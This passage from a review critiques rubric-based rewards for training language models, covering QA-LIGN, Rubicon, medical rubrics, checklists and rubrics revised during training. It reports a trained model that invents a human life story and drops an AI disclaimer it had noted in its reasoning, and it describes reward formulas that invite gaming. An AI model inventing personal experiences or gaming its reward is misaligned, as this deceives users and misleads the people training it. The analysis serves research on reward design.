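so that good scores for help and honesty can't make up for harm. Dineen and colleagues describe this as a cap that a single safety violation triggers. The averaging makes it weaker than that. There are 14 harmlessness dimensions, and a response that fails one gate but earns an A in the other 13 still gets $(13-1)/14 \approx 0.86$ for harmlessness, so its reward drops only from 1 to 0.86. The drop is larger when the judge marks some of the questions as not applicable, but the reward turns negative only if the response does badly across many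 dimensions.

The training reward can favor worse drafts. The policy writes a draft, reflects on it and revises it, and it earns a bonus of ten times any improvement in score. When the revision scores higher, the total reward is $11R_2 - 9R_1$, where $R_1$ is the draft's score and $R_2$ is the revision's. A revision that scores 0.8 therefore earns 3.4 after a draft that scores 0.6, but 13.3 after one that scores −0.5. Harmful drafts persisted through the 100 training steps. Dineen and colleagues attribute this to the short run and expect drafts to improve with more training, but the formula gives the policy an incentive to keep writing bad ones.

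The revised answers became safer. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter model with its safety training removed, and the same model served as judge, because safety-trained models often refuse to evaluate harmful text. After training, it gave unsafe responses to 18.7% of the prompts in six safety test sets. With a standard method that learns from pairs of good and bad responses, the rate was 34.9% after the same number of steps, and it took eight times as many steps to reach 18.4%. On a separate set of attacks designed to get round safety training, the *QA-LIGN* model still failed more than half the time.

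Counting training steps also makes the method look more efficient than it is. Each step has 16 prompts with five responses to each, so 167 questions require 13,360 rulings, and the judge has to score both the draft and the revision. The two methods differ in both their training algorithm and their reward, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the splitting contributed.

### Scoring qualities on a scale

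These methods are of limited use for judging a short story. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that explicit rules would be harder to write for something like a high-quality essay. Rubicon, a system from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, was built for such tasks. Its developers kept the broad qualities and asked experts to define them. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts first named the dimensions that matter for creativity and empathy. Annotators then looked for examples that showed those traits, and the team generated new tasks from the examples.

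The resulting rubric has three criteria. "Relational efficacy" covers genuine, empathetic connection with the user, including the authenticity of the persona. "Intellectual contribution" covers insight and new ways of seeing the question. "Compositional excellence" covers logic, language and rhetoric. Under a further instruction, any response that isn't adapted to the user's situation counts as deficient.

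These definitions are longer than K2's but not much easier to apply, because a judge deciding whether a toast shows "profound insights" still has to rely on its own idea of what is profound.

A second rubric, for a style called Plain Narrative, has the same three headings, each scored from 1 to 5, but is more concrete because it lists indicators under them. The voice should show calm acceptance of fate and restraint in expressing strong feeling. Insight should come from lived experience rather than a lecture. The language should have short sentences, natural speech and specific sensory details. Authenticity matters more than literary polish, and any hint of artificiality counts as a significant failure.

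Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on just over 5,000 examples. Its score rose from 77.8 to 81.9 on one creative-writing benchmark, from 75.7 to 80.1 on another, and from 73.4 to 79.6 on an emotional intelligence test. They used more than 10,000 rubrics of many kinds, so these gains don't measure the separate effect of the empathy or style rubrics. They also report that the benchmark scores didn't consistently reflect the human feedback they collected.

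### The invented trek

To show what the style rubric can do, Huang and colleagues compare the base and trained models' answers to the question "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The base model says that it doesn't have emotions or personal moments as humans do, suggests some experiences that make people feel alive, and asks about the user's own. The trained model describes the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with numb fingers, burning lungs and snow that gives way underfoot, and doesn't indicate that the story is fiction.

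The developers present this as an improvement in style, and in some ways it is, because the base model's answer could have come from any chatbot. But the new answer is false, and the user asked a question, not for a story. People who turn to a chatbot for company are the most likely to ask about its life. It is harder to argue for them than for other users that they know a chatbot has never been to Switzerland and so aren't deceived.

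The rubric has no criterion for honesty about being an AI, and it rewards concrete physical detail, an authentic voice and insight that comes from lived experience. A model has no lived experience, so it can supply such insight only by making up a life or by clearly writing as someone else. In this rubric, "authenticity" means that the voice sounds real, which a model can achieve more easily with a made-up memory than with an honest disclaimer.

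Suppose the policy writes four answers to the same prompt. Three invent a memory, and the judge scores them 12, 11 and 11 out of 15. The fourth is honest, and the judge gives it 5. Under group-relative training, the honest answer gets an advantage of about −1.7, so the policy learns to stop giving it.

A second example suggests that the policy had learned this fairly thoroughly. When asked in Chinese whether its parents had spoiled it, the trained model writes in its reasoning that as an AI it has no real experience but can create a fictional yet "true" story. Its answer omits that disclaimer and describes a father who worked in a textile mill and carried his child to school on his back, then ends by mentioning a daughter of its own.

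Other rubrics would have penalised this. Mu and colleagues mark any claim to human experiences as undesired under all three response types. *QA-LIGN* includes "anthropomorphization" among its 13 honesty dimensions, and its harmlessness dimension "identity deception" might also catch it. But if the response about the trek failed only the anthropomorphization gate and earned top grades for everything else, its reward would fall by only about 0.05. Whether the policy stops inventing memories would then depend on how much the judge's other scores vary within the group.

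A rubric could keep both the honesty and most of the style by requiring the model to present an invented memory as fiction. An answer that began "I haven't lived, but here is how a climber might put it" could then score well on both.

The answer about the trek also isn't very plain. The narrator's body is "a symphony of ache", the shadows stretch "like fingers", and the mountain is "a companion in the act of becoming". Under the rubric, answers should use short, simple sentences and avoid polish and cliché. Huang and colleagues don't print the judge's score for this answer, so it may have been low, but they chose it to illustrate the style. Either the judge applied the plainness criterion loosely or training against the judge produced a different style, and the rubric's quite specific wording didn't prevent it.

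### Discretion, precision and whose values count

The most obvious objection to broad wording is that the judge ends up applying its own preferences instead of the rubric. The trek supports this, as does K2's critic, which is allowed to weigh even mandatory rubrics against its priors. Gunjal and colleagues also got weak results from generic criteria in medicine and science.

Developers can measure the judge's preferences and correct them when people agree about which responses are better. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand and revised the grader's instructions until its judgments matched their labels. Bai and colleagues found that language models could usually pick the response people thought more helpful, honest and harmless, with well over 90% accuracy on an earlier set of 221 comparisons. But if two experienced editors disagree about which toast is warmer, labels from one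 of them will only replace the judge's taste with that editor's. That may still be an improvement, because the developer knows whose taste the judge is applying.

Another reply is that some discretion is desirable. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to use good judgement in new situations. This claim is about the model being trained and doesn't automatically extend to the judge. The trained model needs to understand the reasons behind a rule to handle an unfamiliar request, but consistency matters most for a judge that compares thousands of toasts.

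Precise wording has the opposite weakness, since a response can satisfy every statement and miss the value behind them. For example, OpenAI's rules for soft refusals now count any resource against a response, because the US hotline was a poor answer for users elsewhere. Someone who says she lives in Leeds and wants to die would be better off with a British number, yet a reply that gave her one would lose reward. The developers wanted to help people in distress wherever they live, but the rule addresses only the mistake that one group of annotators made. Dineen and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a fault goes unpenalised if none of their 167 questions covers it.

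Adding more questions helps with known gaps, but keeping some overall judgement in the reward is a better remedy for unknown ones. Mu and colleagues added their rules to a preference model's score, and unnecessary refusals rose slightly when they removed that score for safety prompts. They suggest the same division for essays, such as a rule against slang and human preferences for overall coherence. Anthropic's constitution also combines rules with judgement. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, notes that it moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles but keeps hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. A fixed rule makes sense there because a wrong exception could be catastrophic, which is rarely true of decisions about a toast or a story.

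The hardest objection is that somebody has to choose the values. Bai and colleagues say they chose their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research, and that a larger group of stakeholders should redo the work. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated. Language models wrote most of the questions in *QA-LIGN*, and Rubicon's experts are anonymous. Anthropic's 2026 constitution lists "several Claude models" as authors alongside its staff, so earlier versions of Claude helped write the standards for later ones.

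In 2023 Anthropic asked members of the public to propose statements about how an AI should behave and to vote on each other's proposals on Polis, an online platform. Anthropic (2023) reports broad agreement on most statements, although voters fell into two distinct groups of opinion. The company kept the statements that passed a threshold of consensus in both groups and turned them into 75 principles. Who writes the principles evidently makes a difference, since Anthropic reports that only about half of the concepts and values overlapped with those in its own constitution.

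The exercise also shows how hard it is to turn public opinion into a usable rubric. People wrote statements of the form "The AI should not do X", and Anthropic's researchers had to convert these into instructions for choosing between responses, which they acknowledge was partly subjective. Requiring consensus in both groups removed the statements the groups disagreed on, which are the ones where the choice of values matters most. Some of the remaining principles are too vague to guide the judge. One is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which leaves the judge to decide what counts as good.

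Bai and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid choosing values, even if they hide the choice. Human preference labels express somebody's values too, but a written principle is easier to criticize. Anyone can read the Plain Narrative rubric and object that it rewards restraint over exuberance, or that it omits honesty. But a published rubric doesn't show how the judge interprets it, and in Rubicon's case readers needed the printed examples to see what "authentic" had come to mean.

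## Rubrics written for one task or one prompt

A judge has much less to interpret when the rubric lists what a good answer to one particular prompt contains. Gunjal and colleagues print such a rubric for a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (40 mEq/L) by his weight and by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, but gives a dose of about 150 mEq for the first four hours because correcting the acidity too quickly carries risks.

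| Criterion, slightly condensed | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | Essential | 5 |
| Clearly recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains that the first correction is only partial, to avoid the complications of overcorrection | Important | 4 |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq before noting the lower, safer dose | Important | 3 |
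| Uses the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 values accurately | Important | 3 |
| Mentions that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis and calls for caution | Optional | 2 |
| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection, if it gives the full calculated amount | Pitfall | −1 |

The judge needs almost no medical knowledge to apply most of this rubric, because each criterion is self-contained, meaning it includes the facts needed to check it. The criteria are also specific. The judge would have to rely on its own knowledge of acidosis to check "recommends a safe dose", but it only has to find a number to check "about 150 mEq". The weights rank the criteria, so the dose counts more than a remark about severity.

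Ranking a criterion highly doesn't make it decisive, though. A response that recommended the full 780 mEq could still earn 10 of the 22 positive points, for the formula, the patient's data and the remark about severity.

The pitfall is also confusing. It describes an omission and has a negative weight, so the judge should mark it as met when the response makes that omission. In a chemistry rubric from the same paper, the pitfall also has a weight of −1, but it is worded as something the answer "must not" assume. The researchers' training rule gives credit for satisfying a pitfall. This suits the chemistry wording, but it would reward a response to the bicarbonate prompt for leaving out the risks if the rubric were used as printed.

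The chemistry question is about how "immulcifiers" (presumably "emulsifiers") affect solubility, and the model that wrote the rubric copied the word into a criterion worth 4 points. A response that pointed out the mistake might lose those points. There are usually too many prompt-specific rubrics for anyone to read them all, so errors like this can easily end up in the reward.

### Where the criteria come from

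Having experts write such rubrics is the most expensive method. HealthBench, published in 2025, has 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, nearly ten per conversation. At five minutes per criterion, writing them would take 4,000 hours. For 4,203 of the conversations, it also includes an ideal answer that licensed clinicians vetted. HealthBench is meant for testing models, but Gunjal and colleagues also used part of it for training.

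Two OpenAI models used reference answers to write rubrics for the main training sets: GPT-4o for 20,166 medical questions and o3-mini for 20,625 science questions. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each, close to the instructions' minimum of seven.

The bicarbonate rubric shows why a reference answer helps. The question doesn't indicate that 150 mEq is the right first dose, so without the reference, a model would have had to get the dose from its training or leave it out. But some references contribute much less. The reference for the chemistry question is a single sentence about boric acid being more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the seven criteria comes from that sentence, and the model had to draw the other six from the question and its training. A wrong reference would do more damage than a brief one, because the judge would grade every response against the same error.

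Open-ended requests rarely come with a reference answer. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) write rubrics from the prompt alone. A small model first sorts each prompt into one of six task types, such as creative writing or decision support. GPT-5 then writes criteria with weights from 1 to 3, following a general template and advice for that task type. Another model extracts any requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required phrase, and turns them into code. These steps happen before training starts, so the criteria are the same for every response to a prompt.

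The template is designed specifically for training. In group-relative training, a criterion that every response meets has no effect, so Weng and colleagues tell GPT-5 to favour criteria that can still separate responses when all of them are acceptable. For the retirement toast, "The closing line picks up the story from the opening" would probably remain useful for longer than "Mentions the thirty years of service", which would stop being useful almost immediately.

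For creative writing, at least half of GPT-5's criteria must test something other than whether an element is present, such as whether a conflict has a cause and consequences or whether the ending follows up on what the story set up. GPT-5 should avoid phrases like "overall moving" unless it can turn them into something a judge can check. For advice, the criteria should cover whether the reasons support the recommendation and when the user should not follow it. An answer that says to take the job in another city only if the user's partner can find work there would do well under such a rubric, but Kimi K2's preference for one definite answer would count against it.

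Another way to find useful criteria is to compare responses. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, gives GPT-4.1-mini a prompt with a better and a worse response, or a longer ranked list. The model turns the prompt's explicit requirements into "hard rules" and restates each advantage of the better response as a general "principle". The museum curator's rubric that Lambert reprints uses the same two labels.

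Their instructions, unlike those of Gunjal and colleagues, forbid any criterion that mentions a concrete fact, name or topic, so the 150 mEq requirement would have to become something like "gives a specific and safe recommendation". In medicine, this removes the most useful part of the rubric. The rule matters less for a toast, whose quality depends on few facts, but it also makes the criteria more like the general values that prompt-specific rubrics were supposed to improve on.

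Liu and colleagues then have a judge apply each rubric to the original pair of responses, and they discard the rubric if the judge picks the response labelled as worse. This removes rubrics that mislead the judge, but it can't confirm that the criteria led to a correct choice, since a capable judge may prefer the better response whatever the rubric contains.

For the medical and science prompts, the "better" response is the one that two existing preference models ranked highest. Rubrics derived from those pairs therefore describe the models' preferences, which people may not share. Liu and colleagues use the finished collection to fine-tune a smaller model that writes rubrics from the prompt alone, so new prompts need no comparisons.

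*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* uses sample responses without labelling any as better. Four small models of different sizes answer the prompt, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, lists the ways an answer could fail. The researchers compared these checklists with ones the same larger model wrote from the prompt alone. They rated 50 pairs of checklists by hand and had a GPT-4o model rate 500.

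| | Prompt alone, rated by hand | With sample responses, rated by hand | Prompt alone, rated by GPT-4o | With sample responses, rated by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each item covers one thing | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Covers what matters | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Preferred overall | 38.0% | 56.0% | 40.6% | 51.2% |

Both sets of ratings favour the checklists written with sample responses, and those checklists also led to better training results. The two sets differ on coverage, though the paper describes them as pointing in the same direction. The researchers rated the checklists written with sample responses as more comprehensive, while GPT-4o rated them as less comprehensive. The 50 hand-rated prompts came from the easy part of the benchmark, which may explain some of the difference. Language models may also not be very good at noticing what a rubric leaves out, which would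 be a problem for anyone who relies on one to check rubrics.

### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether the criteria need to be specific to the prompt. They ran training twice with the same policy and judge, once using the prompt-specific rubrics and once using four fixed criteria for every question. The fixed criteria required a response to be free of factual errors, answer all the essential parts of the question, stay concise and meet the user's practical needs.

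The fixed criteria did worse. Gunjal and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the requirements and common mistakes that generic criteria miss. On the bicarbonate question, gpt-4o-mini would have to supply the right dose itself to apply "free of factual errors". But the generic rubric also has only four criteria, equally weighted, while the specific ones have about seven or eight with unequal weights, so their scores can separate the 16 responses in a group more finely. A fairer test would use eight generic criteria, weighted by importance.

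When Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric writers on HealthBench, rubrics from a model that worked from reference answers led to a score 1.1 points higher than physicians' rubrics did. That difference is probably too small to mean anything. The paper gives no margins of error, and what appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in this experiment and 37.2% in another. The physicians' rubrics may also have had an advantage, since HealthBench uses physicians' criteria to score the test. The safest conclusion is that a model with a good reference answer can write rubrics about as useful for training as a physician's.

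The 3.9-point benefit of the reference answer is easier to believe, and it is larger than most of the differences between the models that wrote rubrics without a reference answer.

| Model that wrote the rubrics, without reference answers | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B | 31.1% |

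The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote slightly more useful rubrics than the 32-billion-parameter one. Supplying good answers would probably improve medical rubrics more than switching to a larger model.

How a developer uses those answers matters too. When Gunjal and colleagues fine-tuned the policy to imitate expert answers directly, it scored only 20.4%, below the result for a bare rating. Even their weakest prompt-specific rubrics beat giving the judge the reference answer and no rubric, but only by 0.3 points, which doesn't justify their claim that the rubrics did significantly better.

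Rubrics seem to help weak judges the most. Adding them raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and from 25.3% to 27.9% with gpt-4o-mini. But they made almost no difference with a 14-billion-parameter judge. In a separate test, judges had to distinguish clinicians' ideal answers from versions that o3 had deliberately made worse. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, especially the smaller ones. These pairs are easier to judge than the ones in training, where the policy's 16 attempts may all be flawed in similar ways.

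Weng and colleagues found that rubrics could make a stronger judge less accurate. They used RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge ranks good answers above bad ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 66.3 when it gave each answer one overall mark and 72.2 when it applied a rubric. The newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 80.0 with an overall mark and 77.0 with a rubric. Combining the overall mark with the rubric score gave both models their best results, 76.5 and 84.7 respectively. A stronger judge may notice things that a rubric omits, so replacing its overall judgement with a list of criteria can make the reward worse.

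### Everyday requests

The medical and science questions usually have a correct answer, even if a program can't check it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tests prompt-specific criteria on more ordinary requests. The researchers wrote checklists for 130,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. An item might be whether a text contains three commas or has the tone the user wanted.

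Training differs from Gunjal and colleagues' loop because the policy never receives scores for new responses as it changes. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first writes two responses to each prompt. Qwen2.5-72B then scores each response 25 times on every item, from 0 to 100. A program averages these scores and, if code can check the item, averages in the result of that check. The total is an average of the item scores, weighted by each item's importance from 0 to 100. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item and train the policy to prefer the higher-scoring response with direct preference optimization.

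To stop models from writing overviews instead of responses, the researchers added the same value criterion to every checklist, at the maximum importance of 100. It requires a response to address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material and use a tone that suits the context. The checklists needed it because the items drawn from each prompt didn't rule out an answer that no user would want.

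To isolate the effect of the checklist, the researchers also trained a model without one, using the same judge, nearly the same instructions and 25 overall scores per response. The original model scored 78.1 on InFoBench, which tests how well models follow detailed instructions. Training without the checklist lowered this to 76.1, and training with it raised it to 84.1. On IFEval, which tests exact requirements such as length and format, the original model averaged 77.3, the model trained without the checklist averaged 75.2, and the model trained with it averaged 78.6.

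Training with checklists helped less than training with Skywork, an existing preference model, on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests. Checklists raised the win rate from 33.5% to 36.2%, while Skywork raised it to 44.8%, according to a table of the earlier results reprinted by Liu and colleagues. Some of the gap reflects longer answers. When the benchmark corrects for length, the win rates are 41.5% for Skywork and 37.1% for checklists. Skywork also made the model worse on IFEval. Training with checklists seems better for getting a model to do everything the user asked, and training with the preference model seems better for getting it to write answers that judges like.

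Results from *OpenRubrics* suggest the same division. Liu and colleagues compared a commercial judge that directly chose between two responses with one that used a rubric written by another model. With the rubric, accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on a test of precise instructions and from 71.2% to 79.2% on difficult chat prompts, but fell from 89.6% to 79.6% on ordinary chat. In ordinary conversation, people may prefer a response for reasons that are hard to list, and a judge that follows a rubric can miss them.

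### Writing and advice

The gain from reference answers probably doesn't carry over to creative work, where good responses don't have to share content in the way that good medical answers have to share facts. If an excellent retirement toast used as a reference includes a story about a broken photocopier, a model that extracts criteria from it might require that story in every toast and penalise good toasts that tell a different one. For writing, developers therefore mostly have to rely on the prompt, comparisons between responses or an expert's general advice.

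The most direct evidence about writing comes from an experiment by Weng and colleagues in which only the reward changed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on about 13,000 prompts, none of which had a reference answer. About 5,000 were writing tasks, 3,000 were invented decisions in fields such as healthcare and finance, and the rest tested whether the model followed explicit instructions. One version of the training took its reward from a newer edition of Skywork's preference model than the checklist experiments used.

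| Reward used in training | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| One overall mark from the judge | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall mark and program checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |
| Skywork preference model | 56.1 | 58.7 |

On WritingBench, which tests many kinds of writing, the prompt-specific rubric led to a gain of 7.5 points, compared with 2.8 for the overall rating. The result in medicine was similar, but here no reference answer was involved. The advantage of a prompt-specific rubric over an overall rating therefore seems to extend to writing.

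But the preference model did slightly better than the rubric alone. The full combination was ahead of Skywork by only 0.6 points, and the standard deviations of the two scores are 0.5 and 0.3. These results give a developer who cares only about prose quality little reason to abandon preference models. The case for the rubric is that it improved how well the model followed instructions, which the preference model didn't do on IFEval, and that a developer can read and edit it.

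It is less clear that rubrics for writing need to be specific to each prompt. Weng and colleagues didn't train a model on generic writing criteria, so their experiment has no equivalent of the four fixed criteria in medicine. The closest comparison is with Rubicon, whose developers used a large bank of rubrics, including broad ones for style and empathy. Both teams started from Qwen3-30B-A3B. On a creative-writing benchmark, Rubicon's model scored 82.1 and Weng and colleagues' model scored 82.6, a difference well within the margin of error. On WritingBench, the scores were 77.7 and 79.2. The projects used different training data, so this comparison can't settle the question, but it doesn't suggest that prompt-specific rubrics have a large advantage in creative writing.

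GPT-4.1 judged all of these writing benchmarks, so the scores have the same weakness as Kimi K2's win rates. Weng and colleagues therefore ran a small human check. On 150 prompts, 100 of them writing tasks, three colleagues without special expertise compared answers from the 7-billion-parameter model before and after training. By majority vote, they preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of cases and the original's in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. Four AI judges chose the trained model's answer more often (63.3%) and called fewer ties. People evidently noticed an improvement too, but the check only compared training with no training, so it doesn't show whether they would prefer a model trained with rubrics to one trained with a preference model.

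*OpenRubrics* also reports an improvement in writing. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a judge that had learned to use their rubrics, and the trained model's score on the creative tasks in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests, rose from 50.1 to 54.8. The model trained with checklists scored 51.4. The new judge had also learned from thousands of labelled preferences, so the gain can't be credited to the rubrics alone. The judge's training clearly mattered, because it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average across their tests of judging from 57.7 to 70.1.

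Their example of a creative-writing rubric suggests one reason for caution. The prompt asks for a vivid and unique character, described with strong imagery in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric turns these requirements into three hard rules and adds five principles, including original expressions, a consistent tone and sensory language. One response is a single paragraph about a powerful woman with piercing eyes. The other describes a determined young woman, then drifts into what looks like a multiple-choice question about characters. Two other AI judges preferred the second response for its detail, but the judge with the rubric correctly chose the first.

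It did so mainly because the second response broke the paragraph limit, which a short program could have detected. The example doesn't show whether the five principles would help a judge choose between two single-paragraph descriptions, one with piercing eyes and one with a less familiar image. Liu and colleagues warn that their rubrics may reflect the biases of the underlying models and data, especially where criteria are subjective or depend on culture. If the preferred responses in the training data often mention piercing eyes, a model that looks for what those responses have in common may well write a rubric that rewards that image.

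## Rubrics generated or revised during training

A rubric written in advance becomes less useful as the policy improves, because a criterion that every response meets no longer affects training. Once most of the criteria, such as mentioning the thirty years of service, are met by nearly all the toasts, the remaining differences in reward come from one or two hard criteria and the judge's mistakes.

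The policy also develops faults that the rubric's writers didn't foresee. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a criterion worth 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that meets this criterion but adds an irrelevant remark about acid still gets full marks. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on the single prompt "Write a survey paper about RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers). Some of the surveys contained Python code, which few people would think to forbid in advance.

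Rezaei and colleagues put a bound on the damage. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. If $g_U$ is the training update under the true reward and $g_R$ the update under the rubric, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\|^2}\;\, \|w_I\|_1$$

where $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria and the square root measures how sensitive the probability of response $o$ to prompt $x$ is to the policy's parameters. Adding missing criteria during training therefore tightens the bound. But the proof assumes that everything already in the rubric belongs there and has the right weight. A criterion that nobody wants adds an error that the bound doesn't count, so much depends on what supervises the rubric writer.

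Group-relative training compares only responses to the same prompt within the same step, so changing the rubric between steps doesn't disrupt it. These changes make the reward curve hard to interpret, though, because a falling reward may mean that the policy is getting worse or that the rubric is getting harder to satisfy.

### Adding criteria from current responses

Rezaei and colleagues start with rubrics written by people and add criteria at every training step. The current policy and a comparison model each answer the prompt several times. The comparison model is either the policy before training or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini then compares eight pairs of responses, with one from each model in every pair, and lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover. It turns these into new criteria with positive weights, and a second prompt merges duplicates. This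 leaves about eight new criteria, which the judge applies along with the original ones.

o3-mini is not trained for this task, and its choices are not checked. It is instructed to base every criterion on something in one of the two responses and to watch for reward hacking, but it uses its own judgment about which differences are improvements.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows results after training on 1,500 everyday prompts. The last three columns are win rates.

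| Reward used in training | Score on held-out human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| The same, plus new criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
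| The same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Comparing two responses clearly produced more useful criteria than reading one. But the gain of 8.6 points on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 after correcting for length, so longer answers probably explain much of it. On the corrected measure, the new criteria did no better than the fixed general ones, which Rezaei and colleagues took from the checklist experiments. Arena-Hard provides stronger evidence for revising the rubric. In a separate run on expert science prompts, accuracy on a difficult multiple-choice science test rose from 36.2% with human rubrics to 38.1% with the added criteria.

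The printed examples are less encouraging than the averages. For a chemistry prompt about making a compound from glyoxal, one new criterion forbids switching languages in the middle of the answer, the sort of fault that a fixed rubric misses. Others require purification instructions, monitoring procedures, advice on scaling up and an economic analysis, but another allows only the necessary steps. The criteria shown for the other version of the method are about human neurons and evidently belong to a different prompt. That may only be a mistake in the figure, but it is a reminder that hardly anyone will read the criteria when a program writes new ones for every prompt at every step.

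*DR Tulu* adds a way to discard criteria. The policy, based on Qwen3-8B, searches for sources and writes long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses the results of a web search to write a few criteria for each prompt, which apply throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the current responses, including the policy's search results, and proposes one to five more criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths that the rubric doesn't yet reward. Negative criteria describe faults, such as copying passages word for word from a source to make the citations look accurate.

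After scoring, the program drops any added criterion on which all the responses got the same score. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only the few with the highest. With four toasts and a yes/no criterion, the standard deviation is 0.5 if two toasts meet it, 0.43 if three do, and 0 if all four do.

This keeps the rubric short and useful for ranking, but the standard deviation of a criterion's scores doesn't measure its importance. A criterion about headings that half the reports meet would outrank one about a serious factual error that only a quarter of them make. The program also deletes prohibitions that have worked, because they no longer have any variance. If it deleted the rule against Python code once no survey contained any, GPT-4.1 would have to identify the fault again if it came back.

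Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Most of that gain didn't depend on revising the rubrics, since training with only the initial search-based ones scored at most about 2 points lower, although the gap widened as training went on. Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the starting model. After 1,000 steps the average was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. In the Qwen3-8B run, the rubric writer read only the final answers because the full search records were too long for it. The rubric writer apparently doesn't need to be much more capable than the policy if it can compare many responses. All four benchmarks reward well-supported information, so these results may not apply to tasks such as writing a toast, which doesn't require looking up sources.

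### A new rubric for every pair

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge write a new rubric each time it compares two responses, rather than keeping a list of criteria for each prompt. The judge follows a fixed document, called a meta-rubric, that sets out how to write criteria, which kinds to prioritise and which failures are never acceptable. This helps the judge turn general values into specific criteria. For example, a meta-rubric might require the judge to consider how a response treats the people it concerns. If one of two toasts to a colleague jokes about her divorce, the judge could add the criterion "does not embarrass her in front of the guests". That criterion would be pointless if neither toast mentioned her private life.

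The judge first lists the differences between the responses, then writes weighted criteria that address them. For each criterion $k$ it gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (the first response is much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program combines the verdicts using the weights $w_k$:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If the first toast has a much better anecdote (weight 3, verdict 2) but a slightly weaker ending (weight 2, verdict −1), its score is (6 − 2)/5 = 0.8. To avoid comparing every pair in a group, the training program picks one response at random as a reference and compares the rest with it. It then adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each requirement that code can check.

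One weakness of this arrangement is that it scores responses in the same group on different criteria. One toast may get 0.8 for being funnier than the reference and another may get 0.8 for being shorter, and the update treats them as equally good.

Human preferences guide revisions to the meta-rubric, but only before training. A language model proposes edits to the meta-rubric, and the judge applies each version to about 2,000 pairs that people have labelled. Each version's score is the share of pairs on which the judge agrees with the labels. The search keeps the best four of 32 versions in each round. The model that proposes the edits receives only these scores, not the pairs, which makes it harder to write rules that fit particular examples. For specialised domains, people examine the judge's errors and approve the changes.

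Refining the experts' first draft of the meta-rubric raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%. Accuracy was 86.2% when the judge wrote the rubric from the prompt alone, and 88.9% when it saw the responses but skipped the list of differences.

Jia and colleagues then trained the same policy on the same data with three different rewards. "Pointwise" means the judge followed the meta-rubric but scored each response alone.

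| Reward | IFEval | IFScale | EQ-Bench | JudgeMark-v2 | Chinese SimpleQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | 82.3 | 54.8 | 82.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 68.4 |
| Pointwise | 82.7 | 56.2 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| Pairwise | 83.0 | 59.0 | 81.2 | 54.4 | 79.1 | 71.3 |

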